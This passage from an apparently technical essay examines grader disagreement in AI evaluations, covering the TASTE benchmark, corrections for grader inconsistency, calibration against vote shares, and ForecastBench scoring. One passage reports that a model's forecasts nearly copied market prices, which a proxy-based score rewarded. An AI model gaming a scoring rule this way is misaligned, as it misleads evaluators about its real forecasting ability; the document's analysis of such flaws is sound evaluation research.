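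The paper argues that the 77% may be slightly too low because this method combines scores from people who use the scale differently. A strict researcher's 3 can be higher praise than a generous researcher's 4. In their summary of the paper, Baig and colleagues also give a more typical measure, which uses only held-out researchers who scored both proposals. That measure gives 83% agreement but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

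The 77% figure may also be too high. Baig and colleagues tested their filters on the same judgments they used to estimate human agreement, so some of the improvement may be luck that would not recur with new proposals. The figure also depends on which pairs they removed to stay under the limit of ten. Removing pairs at random gave figures from 70% to 82%. Removing every pair that contains any of the four most common proposals leaves 52 pairs and gives about 70%.

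At publication in August 2026, the best of 19 AI models was Anthropic's Fable 5, at 60%. Someone guessing at random on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even this result was barely distinguishable from chance. On the 52 pairs without the most common proposals, Fable 5 scored 62%, and its gap to the human estimate shrank from 17 points to about 8. Kimi K3 (59%) and Opus 5 (51%), both released after Fable 5, did no better on the full set.

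The comparison with humans is also somewhat uneven. The models did worse than the researchers, but the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and the models had not.

### Clear cases and contested ones

TASTE covers a small part of the task of judging proposals. With 45 prompts, three possible pairs per prompt and four researchers, there were about 540 judgments comparing proposals for the same prompt, and few passed every filter.

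| Requirement | Same-prompt judgments left |
|---|---|
| None | about 540 |
| Different scores after discussion | 353 |
| Strong confidence | 65 |
| Scores at least two points apart | 19 |
| No proposal in more than ten pairs | 18 |

A good reason to be this selective is that researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. On a benchmark built from those judgments, a model that guessed at random would have scored almost as well as an expert.

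Because TASTE only includes pairs scored at least two points apart, it mostly tests clear cases. About 72% of the scores researchers gave were 2s or 3s, and two proposals with those scores can never be two points apart. Every pair therefore includes at least one proposal that the researcher rated 1, 4 or 5. Someone choosing among several decent proposals has to make the comparisons that TASTE leaves out. A model could do well on the benchmark by recognizing unusually weak or strong proposals and still be no help with that choice.

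The cases are also clear mainly to the researcher who labeled them. Most held-out votes went against the key on 16 of the 92 pairs and were evenly split on another six. Fable 5 matched the key on 64% of the 63 pairs where most held-out votes supported it and on 56% of the 16 where most opposed it. Kimi K3, the second-best model, matched it on 57% and 56%. With only 16 opposed pairs, it is hard to tell whether the models match the key more often when held-out researchers agree with it.

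Evaluators can keep contested items if something other than opinion can settle them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests a different research skill, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. A model's score depends on how much computing power it needs to match an expert's result. An experiment that experts would have argued about counts as much as an obvious one, because the result shows whether it was worth running. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts. This is compatible with the low scores on TASTE, since a model may be good at choosing the next experiment and bad at judging a whole proposal.

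There is no such test for TASTE's discarded judgments, and low agreement could mean that researchers were rushed or that they really disagreed. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Readers objected that this is too little time to form a considered opinion, and a separate comparison by Baig and colleagues gives the objection some support. It used longer proposals, without confidence ratings or discussion, and agreement was about 50%. Baig and colleagues concluded that the reviewers had needed more time as well as a discussion. With an hour per proposal, some of the unsure judgments in TASTE might have become confident and widely shared.

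Baig and colleagues also collected judgments on 24 other prompts, using a slightly different method and only four of the ten researchers. They left these judgments out of the main dataset and describe them as lower in quality because the researchers agreed much less. They may be right, but the researchers could also have disagreed because they read the proposals carefully and wanted different things from research.

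## Telling grader error from genuine disagreement

When graders disagree about an item, some may have made a mistake, they may be applying different standards, or the item may allow more than one answer. Ideally, a correction would remove only the mistakes.

An error is an answer that a grader would take back after noticing a slip, rereading the item or learning a relevant fact. An item is ambiguous if careful graders with the same standard can still reach different answers. Graders differ in standard if they agree about what an item says or shows but disagree about, for example, what should count as abusive or as a good answer. Genuine disagreement is the disagreement that remains after errors are removed, so it includes both ambiguity and differences of standard.

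*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) similarly distinguishes error, such as a slip of attention, from plausible variation. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the graders can't all be right. The paper calls separating error from plausible variation an open challenge.

### A blurred image, an ambiguous sentence and an abusive comment

Suppose half the graders mistake a cat in a blurry photo for a dog. They weren't careless, and looking again wouldn't help, but seeing the original photo would. If the evaluation tests whether an AI system can identify the animal, their answers are errors, and the label should come from the original photo. If it tests whether the system sees what people see in a blurry picture, an even split is the right answer.

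In one of Plank's examples, a person is asked if everything is OK and replies, "I'm just mad at my agent." One grader takes this as a no because something is wrong, and another takes it as a yes because nothing serious is wrong, though both have understood the words. Asking the speaker might settle the disagreement, but the speaker may not have had a clear yes or no in mind.

Sometimes a sentence looks ambiguous because graders are applying different standards to it. For example, if told that some students passed an exam, many people would infer in ordinary conversation that some failed. A logician would not, since all of them may have passed. If the instructions don't specify which kind of inference to use, graders will split. Neither group has made an error, and the evaluator can fix the problem by adding one line to the instructions.

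When some groups find a comment abusive and others don't, part of the split may come from missing information rather than different standards. A grader who doesn't recognize a coded slur will call the comment harmless. Another may call a word abusive because they don't know that members of a group use it affectionately among themselves. Both might change their answers after an explanation. If people still disagree once everyone knows what the words mean, more facts about the comment won't settle it.

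### Tests an evaluator can run

The simplest test is to ask the same grader twice, far enough apart that they have forgotten their first answer. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used a large dataset of online comments in which some graders had judged the same comment more than once. On comments that 55% to 60% of graders called toxic, graders contradicted their own earlier answer 29% of the time, so a good part of the disagreement on those comments came from individual graders' inconsistency.

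This test can mislead in both directions. A grader who misunderstood the instructions will give the same wrong answer twice, and a grader who changes their answer may not have made a mistake. Gordon and colleagues mention a fact-checker who judges an article differently on a second reading because a different part of it caught their attention.

Asking for reasons catches some mistakes that repetition misses. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), graders judged whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither, and explained each answer. Weeks later they saw all the explanations, including their own, and said whether each one made sense. One item had four explanations for "contradiction" and one for "entailment". Nobody accepted the entailment explanation, not even its author, so the researchers counted that label as an error. On another item, the other graders accepted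 an explanation for "contradiction" but its author did not, and the researchers counted that label as an error too.

Letting graders overrule only their own labels protects minority views well, because a majority cannot vote a label out. It is worse at catching errors that a grader sticks to. It is also slow, with each grader spending about 41 hours on 500 items, or roughly five minutes per item.

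If graders give ratings, the evaluator can check whether they form two peaks. Ten ratings of 3 on a five-point scale have the same average as five 1s and five 5s, but the second pattern suggests two camps. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* argues that averaging such ratings, or turning them into yes-or-no labels, causes poor calibration in models trained on them. However, peaks are hard to identify with few graders. If there are no camps and each of the five values is equally likely, five graders will leave the middle value empty by chance about a third of the time, compared with about 1% of the time for twenty graders. Two peaks can also come from a mistake, such as half the graders reading the scale backwards.

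Finally, the evaluator can check whether the same people repeatedly take the same side, as the four outvoted graders did in the example of short and thorough answers. Slips would not produce that pattern. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reanalyzed the VariErr data and found that one grader chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often. The graders may have different standards or just different habits, and their explanations are a better guide to which.

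Known groups, such as men and women, make this check easier to run but also easier to misread. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) reports that men and women called nearly the same share of texts ironic in one dataset (32% and 30%), yet their majorities differed on 26% of items. Some of that difference may be chance, because the majorities of small groups often differ. If 30% of people of either gender would call a text ironic, three men and three women will reach different majorities 34% of the time. Most real texts are more clear-cut, so the chance rate should be lower, but it won't be zero. An evaluator can estimate it by shuffling the gender labels among the graders and counting the differing majorities again.

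### Removing inconsistency and keeping opinions

Gordon and colleagues based a correction on the first of these tests. They try to estimate each grader's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. The correction removes each grader's departures from their own primary label but keeps the differences between graders' primary labels.

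For yes-or-no items, let q be the chance that an answer differs from the grader's primary label. Two answers from the same person differ if exactly one of them is a departure, which has a probability of 2q(1 − q). Setting this equal to r, the observed rate of self-contradiction, and solving for q gives

q = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

For the comments with a self-contradiction rate of 29.1%, q is 0.176.

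The next step corrects the vote share. Let s be the share of graders who said yes and s* the share whose primary label is yes. The yes votes come from people in the second group who answered as usual and from everyone else who departed from their usual answer:

s = (1 − q)s* + q(1 − s*)

Solving for s* gives

s* = (s − q) / (1 − 2q)

If six of ten graders call a comment toxic, the corrected share s* is 0.424 / 0.648, or about 65%. (In their worked example, Gordon and colleagues set aside 18% of the labels as departures and divide the rest 54 to 28, the same ratio apart from rounding.) If nine of ten call it toxic and q is 0.1, s* is 100%, because slips alone would explain the one dissenting vote. The last step is to draw at least ten labels per item from the corrected shares and score the AI system against them.

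Going from 60% to 65% is a mild form of extremizing that multiplies the log odds by about 1.6. Here the factor comes from how often graders contradict themselves, so the evaluator doesn't need gold items.

The correction needs many repeated judgments. With 100 of them and a self-contradiction rate of 29%, the 95% interval for q is about 0.11 to 0.26. The toxicity dataset had more than 100,000 repeated judgments.

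The table shows how often graders agreed with the majority answer in four other datasets, before and after the correction. This agreement rate is also the highest accuracy an AI system could reach if evaluators scored it against individual graders instead of the majority.

| Task | Before | After | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% | 27% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% | 2% |
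| Meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% | 77% |
| Object in a small photo | 90.1% | 91.1% | 10% |

Inconsistency seems to explain most of the small amount of disagreement about word meanings and almost none of the disagreement about adult content. But only the adult-content figures come from repeated judgments. For the other three tasks, Gordon and colleagues predicted each grader's answers from those of similar graders and counted whatever they could not predict as noise. When they tried both methods on the adult-content data, the prediction method gave a q of 0.226 instead of 0.054 and would have removed about 21% of the disagreement instead of 2%. So the 27% and 77% figures may be far too high. The prediction method also works badly for a grader who consistently holds an opinion few others share, as the researchers acknowledge.

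For toxic comments, a system that always gives the majority answer has a perfect AUROC of 1 against majority labels. It scored 0.73 against labels corrected for graders' inconsistency, and would have scored 0.70 without that correction, so most of the drop came from stable differences of opinion. A real classifier's AUROC fell from 0.97 against majority labels to 0.73 against the corrected labels.

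Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had judged the same comment at least three times, treating that person's most common answer as their primary label. The correction brought accuracy 27% closer, and AUROC 36% closer, to the values based on those labels, which is useful but leaves most of the distortion in place.

The correction also preserves consistent mistakes. If three of ten graders think the instructions exclude insults aimed at politicians, they will call such insults non-toxic every time, and the formula will count their misreading as genuine disagreement. To find the misreading, an evaluator would have to ask the graders for their reasons.

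### Whether one person's doubt can stand in for a crowd

All these tests need several judgments per item. It would be cheaper to ask a few graders how unsure they are and assume that people disagree on the items those graders are unsure about.

In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) tested this on small, blurry photos for which earlier researchers had collected about 51 votes each. They chose 1,000 photos, mostly ones that voters had disagreed on, and asked 248 people for probabilities. Each person gave the most likely category, a second if they wished, and any they could rule out. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, has answers from about six people per photo.

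The spread in these six people's averaged probabilities had a correlation of about 0.6 with the spread in the 51 votes, so it explains roughly 36% of the variation in the votes' spread. That is useful but not enough to replace the votes. The instructions also asked people to consider how 100 other crowd workers might answer, so their probabilities were partly guesses about the vote share. The correlation might be lower if people reported only their own doubts.

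Collins and colleagues give an example in which the share of votes differs widely from the average stated probability. If everyone is 51% sure that a photo shows one thing and 49% sure that it shows another, the first gets 100% of the votes, but its average stated probability is 51%. Asking any one person for a probability would reveal doubt that the vote share doesn't show.

One person's stated uncertainty is a reasonable guide to whether a comment is ambiguous, but a poor guide to whether people judge it by different standards. Suppose half of all readers are certain that a comment is abusive and the other half are certain that it isn't. Asking any one of them how sure they are would suggest that the comment is an easy case. To find differences of standard, it makes more sense to ask graders what share of people would call the comment abusive.

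Asking for probabilities did not save time either. People took a median of 32 seconds to give a set of probabilities and about 1.8 seconds to vote, so collecting six people's probabilities took about 190 seconds per photo, while collecting 51 votes took about 90. Asking for probabilities is more attractive when the graders must be specialists and finding 51 of them is impossible.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024), in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, got somewhat better results with sentences. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged each pair of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Two or three other people had each rated, with a single number, how likely the second sentence was given the first. Jiang and colleagues converted each pair's votes to a number, counting entailment as 1, neutral as 0.2 and contradiction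 as 0. The correlation between these numbers and the ratings was 0.70, or 0.77 when they compared only the rankings.

Five language models also rank in the same order of calibration under both kinds of judgment. If an evaluator only wants to know which model matches people best, two or three numbers per item may be enough.

A single number can't show how people are divided. The converted votes come to 0.2 whether everyone says "neutral" or 20% say "entailment" and 80% say "contradiction." Jiang and colleagues point out that sentence pairs rarely draw many votes for both entailment and contradiction, which helps explain why the method works there. That kind of split may be common for comments that some people find harmless and others find abusive.

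### The case against a single correct label

Researchers have long known that graders disagree, but they mostly treated the disagreement as noise to remove by voting or filtering. Plank's paper collects objections to this practice from several fields. Plank cites a study of sentence pairs in which at least 20% of the items showed plausible variation in their labels, and urges researchers to publish every grader's label for at least part of their data. Plank also complains that even researchers who train models on divided labels usually test them against a single correct label.

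*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that expected calibration error (ECE) can be high even for a classifier that predicts exactly how people divide on every item. If 60% of people would choose a label, this classifier gives it 60%. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is much lower, and ECE counts that gap as underconfidence. On part of ChaosNLI, this perfect predictor had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. Those items had divided earlier graders, so the error would be smaller on a typical dataset.

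Baan and colleagues propose comparing the predicted shares with the vote shares item by item instead. Their main measure is half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, if people divide 60–40–0 over three labels and a model predicts 80–15–5, the distance is (20 + 25 + 5) / 2 = 25 points, or 0.25. Temperature scaling reduced the language model's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance only fell from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer predictions almost exactly matched the votes than before.

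Baan and colleagues warned that telling disagreement from noise, such as answers from spammers, is an important challenge. Later, *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) examined what researchers, including those who want to preserve disagreement, assume about why people disagree. VariErr, with its two rounds of judgments, came out the same year.

### Fitting corrections to votes instead of majorities

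If majority labels are the wrong target for measuring calibration, they are also the wrong target for correcting it. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer on every item in a set, and 70% of graders agree with each answer. The majority always agrees with the model, so temperature scaling fitted to majority labels raises the 90% toward 100%. Fitting to the votes instead gives a temperature of about 2.6, which lowers the 90% to 70%.

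Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built a small artificial dataset with two groups of clear items and a third group that would divide annotators 70–30. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels cut the expected calibration error (ECE) measured against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE measured against the labels individual annotators would give from 6.3% to 9.6%. An evaluator who had only the majority labels would have thought the scaling worked.

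They then tested real classifiers on the blurry photos with 51 votes each and on ChaosNLI. The table shows one model for each dataset and its ECE measured against individual annotators' labels.

| Temperature scaling fitted to | Photos | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| All votes | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| One random vote per item | 1.5% | 2.8% |

One vote per item is enough because the method fits a single number to thousands of items. If 70% of people favor an answer on many items, single votes from randomly chosen people will favor it about 70% of the time. Evaluators who can't afford many graders per item can still fit this correction, though they can't check how well it works on any particular item.

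The best results came from a more flexible correction fitted to all the votes, which reduced the error by 55% to 87% compared with temperature scaling on majority labels. That range covers two models on each of four datasets. Two of the datasets used simulated dermatologists, whose disagreements depended on the diagnosis but not on the individual image. With real annotators, the reduction was 71% to 84%. The flexibility doesn't explain the improvement, because the same correction fitted to majority labels did slightly worse than temperature scaling on both the photos and the sentences.

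Tao and colleagues treat annotators' disagreement as inherent in the task, so a correction fitted to the votes will match the annotators' mistakes as well as their opinions.

### How much a correction gains without retraining

Bisharat and colleagues studied 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five crowd workers had identified as cyberbullying. All five workers agreed on the severity level for only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers asked whether a model trained on majority labels could learn to predict how people divide without retraining. They measured the squared distance between the predicted and actual shares of workers choosing each level, a version of the Brier score. Even a perfect model would score about 0.069, because five workers are a small sample of the people who might have rated each comment.

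| Step | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling on majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| More flexible correction on majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Flexible correction on all workers' labels | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retraining on all workers' labels, then correcting | 0.137 | 70% |

Retraining added little, so an existing model plus a correction gives most of the benefit. Temperature scaling on majority labels helped a great deal here because the model was overconfident even by the standard of majority labels. The correction reduced that overconfidence, but not by enough, so the result need not contradict Tao and colleagues. On two other datasets, of irony and of abuse aimed at chatbots, the flexible correction on all labels did no better than temperature scaling.

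Corrections like these improve the average match but don't help much to find the contested items. The model's uncertainty separated contested comments from clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, and the AUROC stayed near chance after correction. An evaluator can't use this kind of uncertainty to decide which items need more graders.

The cyberbullying dataset doesn't record who the workers were, so Bisharat and colleagues used the irony dataset to test whether the benefit is equal for men and women. They measured it with Brier scores against each group's own labels.

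| Model | Men's labels | Women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| Same model, corrected | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on all labels | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Both groups gained from each step, but the gap between them stayed just under 0.04. A model that gives one distribution per text can't match both groups when they see the text differently. Part of the gap may also be an artifact, since a group with fewer labels or more varied ones is harder to predict even for a perfect model. The comparison covers only one split, by gender, on a low-stakes task, so it is weak evidence of, for instance, how well a toxicity model serves the people a comment attacks. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the developer explicitly specify whose judgments the model should follow.

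### Calibrated or faithful to the graders

When an item has a true answer, matching the truth and matching people's uncertainty can be different goals. For *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, a preprint based on medical images from the DiagnosUs app, researchers collected people's probabilities, recalibrated them, and trained classifiers on the result. These classifiers were more accurate and closer to experts' judgments, but the researchers also reported a trade-off between a classifier's calibration and how well it matches human uncertainty.

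If people are miscalibrated, some trade-off between calibration and faithfulness to their uncertainty is unavoidable. In the blast-cell experiment, most of the images that graders rated somewhat below 50% on average did show a blast cell. A classifier that gives such an image a high probability is calibrated, and one that gives it 40% reflects how unsure the graders were. A hospital would want the calibrated classifier, while a researcher studying which images confuse people would want the one that reflects the graders' uncertainty.

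### When preserving disagreement preserves mistakes

Critics of this approach can reply that much disagreement is error. *EVADE* (2025), a follow-up to VariErr, cites several studies that found labeling errors in widely used benchmarks. Some of the disagreements in TASTE were also misreadings, which an evaluation should not preserve.

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) suspected that the reported benefits of keeping disagreement come partly from correcting mistakes. When researchers collect more labels per item, they keep the spread of opinion, but they also replace wrong majority labels with right ones. To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues had 480 people judge images of digits. About six people judged each image, answering yes, no or unsure for each digit.

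The new majority label differed from the original label for about 3% of handwritten digits and about 33% of digits that a model had generated to be ambiguous. On the handwritten digits that divided people, testing against the new labels raised models' measured accuracy by about three points, whichever labels the models had been trained on. Training on the full spread of answers still improved calibration more than training on the new majority labels did, so the benefits of keeping disagreement were not all due to corrected labels.

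Even here, whether a label is wrong depends on what it is meant to record. The original labels of the handwritten digits come from the writing process, so the label "4" on a digit that most people read as a 9 may match what the writer meant but not what the digit looks like.

Keeping random slips in the data also pulls the vote shares on yes-or-no items toward 50%, which makes people look more divided than they are. Suppose everyone agrees that a comment is harmless, but graders press the wrong button 10% of the time. The vote share for "toxic" will be about 10%. An AI system that correctly predicts 0% will look ten points off, while one that predicts 10% will get a perfect score for reproducing the slips. If 90% of people really find a comment toxic, the same rate of slips reduces the share to 82%.

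Careless errors alone can't explain the disagreement in the cyberbullying data. If every comment had one correct severity level and the five workers erred independently, each worker would have to be wrong about 47% of the time for all five to agree on only 4.1% of comments. Some of the disagreement is probably still carelessness, but nobody can measure how much because the dataset doesn't record which worker gave which label.

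Bisharat and colleagues did not filter out unreliable workers because, they argued, any filter imposes a view of whose judgments are valid. That is a fair objection to filters that reward agreement with the majority. It applies much less to checking whether each grader's own answers are consistent, since a grader with an unpopular opinion can pass that test as easily as anyone else.

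## What an adjustment does to the AI system's score

Adjusting graders' probabilities changes AI systems' scores without changing their outputs, and sometimes it changes their ranking too.

### When two systems swap places

Suppose graders give an item an average probability of 0.60, system A outputs 0.62 and system B outputs 0.80. A's squared error is 0.0004 and B's is 0.04, so A scores better. Extremizing by a factor of 3 raises the reference value to 0.77. A's squared error is then 0.0225 and B's is 0.0009, so B scores better.

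For any outputs a and b and reference value r,

(b − r)² − (a − r)² = 2(b − a)(m − r)

where m is the midpoint of the two outputs, (a + b)/2. If b is the higher output, the right-hand side is positive when r is below the midpoint, so A has the smaller error. When r is above the midpoint, B does. The systems therefore swap places exactly when an adjustment takes the reference value across the midpoint, which is 0.71 here. Moving the reference value from 0.60 to 0.70 would change both scores but not the winner.

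Any factor above about 2.2 raises 0.60 above 0.71. The factors that suited past geopolitical forecasts ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9, so an evaluator could justify either winner by choosing a factor within that range.

Which system should win depends on what the evaluation measures. If the item is a factual claim and 0.77 is the better estimate of the chance that it is true, B should win. B's expected Brier score is 0.178 and A's is 0.200, although A will do better on this item if the claim is false. But if 0.60 is the share of readers who would call a comment toxic, A is off by 2 points and B by 20. In that case, B wins after the adjustment only because the adjustment moved the reference value 17 points away from the correct one.

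Other scoring rules can have a slightly different crossing point. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the true probability is 0.70 and two forecasters say 0.60 and 0.79. Squared error favors 0.79, because the true probability is just above the midpoint of the two forecasts, 0.695. The logarithmic score favors 0.60, because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

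The errors add up over an evaluation, and a system can win most items but still lose overall. The table shows three items before and after extremizing by a factor of 3.

| Graders' average | Extremized | A says | B says | Errors before (A, B) | Errors after (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.0004, 0.0400 | 0.0225, 0.0009 |
| 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.0004, 0.0225 | 0.0625, 0.0064 |
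| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0, 0.1600 | 0, 0.1600 |
| Total | | | | 0.0008, 0.2225 | 0.0850, 0.1673 |

Extremizing gives B the first two items, but A keeps the lower total because B was so far off on the third.

On each item, the adjustment changes the gap between the systems' scores by 2 × (b − a) × (the shift in the reference value). On the first item, that is 2 × 0.18 × 0.17, or about 0.06 in B's favor. If both systems give the same output on an item, that item cannot affect their ranking, however far its reference value moves.

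The formula also shows which systems an adjustment helps. Extremizing raises high reference values and lowers low ones, so it favors systems that give probabilities close to 0 or 1. A recalibration curve with a slope below 1 favors systems that give probabilities closer to 0.5, and one with a negative intercept favors systems that tend to give low probabilities.

### Noisy and biased reference values

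Random error in the reference value does less harm than one might expect. Suppose the right value is t and the reference value is t plus an error that averages zero. A system that says a then has an expected squared error of

(a − t)² + variance of the error

The second term is the same for every system, so it raises all their expected scores equally and leaves their expected ranking unchanged.

Suppose the right value is 0.70 and two systems give 0.65 and 0.80. Their squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.0100. If the reference value is 0.60 half the time and 0.80 the other half, their average errors become 0.0125 and 0.0200. Both errors rise by 0.01, so the first system's error is still lower by 0.0075. If the reference value is always 0.75, it has no noise, but the second system has the lower error.

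A noisy reference value with the right mean is therefore better than a steady one with the wrong mean, as long as there are enough items for the noise to average out. Real outcomes are an extreme case of a noisy reference value. An event with a probability of 77% comes out as either 1 or 0, but the outcomes of many such events average about 0.77, so the Brier score works.

Majority voting can turn noise into bias. Suppose 60% of the relevant population would call a comment toxic, and the evaluator asks five people at random. The share who say yes varies from one group of five to the next but averages 60%, while the majority says yes 68% of the time. Now suppose one system predicts 62% and another predicts 70%. The first has the lower expected error if the evaluator scores them against the vote share, but the second has the lower expected error if the evaluator uses the majority label. Asking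 more people increases the bias, because the majority of a large group would almost always say yes.

The argument also requires the noise to be unrelated to the systems' outputs. If graders saw a system's answer before giving their own, or if its developer trained it on the same graders' labels, the system may share their errors and score better than it should.

### Scoring forecasts before the outcome

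Forecasting researchers also have to score people without knowing the answers, for example when questions won't resolve for years. Witkowski and colleagues proposed proxy scoring rules, which use an estimate in place of the outcome. Their quadratic version gives a forecast y a score of 1 − (y − proxy)². They proved that reporting the true probability uniquely maximizes a forecaster's expected score if and only if the proxy's mean equals that probability.

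The test of the rule used 98 geopolitical questions that 426 people had answered in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. The proxy was the average forecast, extremized with a factor of 2. The test measured how often proxy scores identified the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs who had answered many of the same questions. With 30 questions, proxy scores did so about 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on the real outcomes.

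The proxy did slightly better than the outcomes with four questions or fewer, probably because a probability is less noisy than a 0 or a 1, but it did worse with more questions. Witkowski and colleagues take this as a sign that the proxy was slightly biased, since more questions reduce noise but not bias. They didn't test an average without extremizing, so we don't know how much extremizing helped.

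An evaluation that scores AI systems against graders' probabilities uses those probabilities as a proxy, so extremizing them (moving them closer to 0 or 1) helps only if it reduces the proxy's bias.

### ForecastBench and its human baseline

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) originally used a proxy to score forecasts on its "market questions", which came from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Until a question resolved, it scored each forecast by its squared distance from the site's crowd forecast of the previous day. Once the answer was known, it scored the forecast against that instead.

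This kind of scoring rewards models for copying the market. On the main leaderboard, models can see a market price from about ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Suppose the market price is 70% when the true probability is 60%, and the price doesn't change. A model that copies the market gets a perfect proxy score, while a model that correctly forecasts 60% gets a worse one. This can happen even if the market is right on average.

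ForecastBench now seems to leave unresolved market questions out of its scores. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reproduced the superforecasters' published market score using only the 57 resolved questions of the 90 they had answered.

The market price still matters, because ForecastBench uses it to adjust for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formulas. For a market question, the adjusted score is

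forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score + average difficulty

This adjustment cannot change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, since it subtracts the same amounts from all their scores. It matters for comparing superforecasters, who answered their questions in July 2024, with current AI systems, which have answered different ones. That comparison is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market doesn't depend much on which questions they answered.

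Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted the average adjusted score into the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √score). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced it because Brier scores are hard to explain. The index doesn't change anyone's rank on a given day, but its values are hard to compare across dates. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traced the fall to a rise of about 37% in the question pool's average difficulty.

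ForecastBench does not recalibrate or extremize the superforecasters' median. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters did not work in teams and that the benchmark used no advanced method to combine their forecasts. Good Judgment also says that about eight people answered each question, compared with at least 16 in its own basic service. A plain median may understate what a group of good forecasters can do.

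Correcting the human forecasts would change only the humans' score, because ForecastBench scores everyone against real outcomes. In August, the leading AI system on market questions, from Cassi AI, had an index of 76.6, against 75.6 for the superforecasters, a gap of about 0.005 in Brier score. Extremizing improved the crowd's Brier score by the same amount on the Metaculus questions described earlier, so a similar gain for the superforecasters would erase Cassi's lead.

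An adjustment might help the superforecasters less, or even worsen their score, because they had all seen the same market prices and so shared more evidence than a typical crowd. The ranking was also uncertain before any adjustment. Dominus estimates that the superforecasters beat the market's Brier score by 0.017, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference between Cassi and the superforecasters overall.

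Whether it is fair to correct only the human forecasts depends on what the comparison is for. Teams that enter AI systems on the main leaderboard can combine several models and adjust the result however they like. If the goal is to find out which side can produce the best forecast, it seems fair to let the human side do the same. But the correction should be chosen using earlier questions, because choosing it in hindsight would give the humans an advantage the AI teams did not have. If the goal is to find out whether an AI system forecasts better than a typical superforecaster does unaided, a corrected median is the wrong baseline.

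### Which metrics notice an adjustment

Some metrics do not change when an evaluator adjusts the reference values. Suppose graders' averages for four items are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and an AI system gives the same numbers. Extremizing by a factor of 3 changes the reference values to about 0.02, 0.23, 0.77 and 0.98, while a majority cutoff changes them to 0, 0, 1 and 1.

| Metric | Graders' averages | Extremized | Cutoff at 50% |
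|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Mean absolute error | 0 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the items, so extremizing every average in the same way doesn't change it. The cutoff lowers it by creating ties. Correcting graders individually before averaging can also change it, because the averages may end up in a different order.

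Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. Adding a constant to every reference value or stretching the whole scale evenly doesn't change the correlation, but extremizing changes the scale unevenly, so the correlation falls slightly. All of these adjustments change absolute and squared error.

With absolute error, noise in the reference value no longer adds the same amount to every system's score, so scoring against outcomes or single votes rewards exaggeration. If an event has a probability of 77%, a forecaster who says 77% has an expected absolute error of 0.35 against the outcome. Saying 100% reduces it to 0.23.

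### Ratings that are not probabilities

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues faced several of these choices in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), when they tested how well models judge arguments in philosophy, AI safety and similar fields. Each item is a short text defending a position and a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, such as how central its target is to the position and how successfully it attacks that target, and also give an overall rating.

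These ratings are degrees of quality, not probabilities. For example, one critique of an argument for approval voting received overall ratings of 0.35, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.27 from four experts. They agree that it is fairly weak but has some merit. Extremizing their average by a factor of 3 would give 0.09, as if they had all been hedging about whether the critique was worthless.

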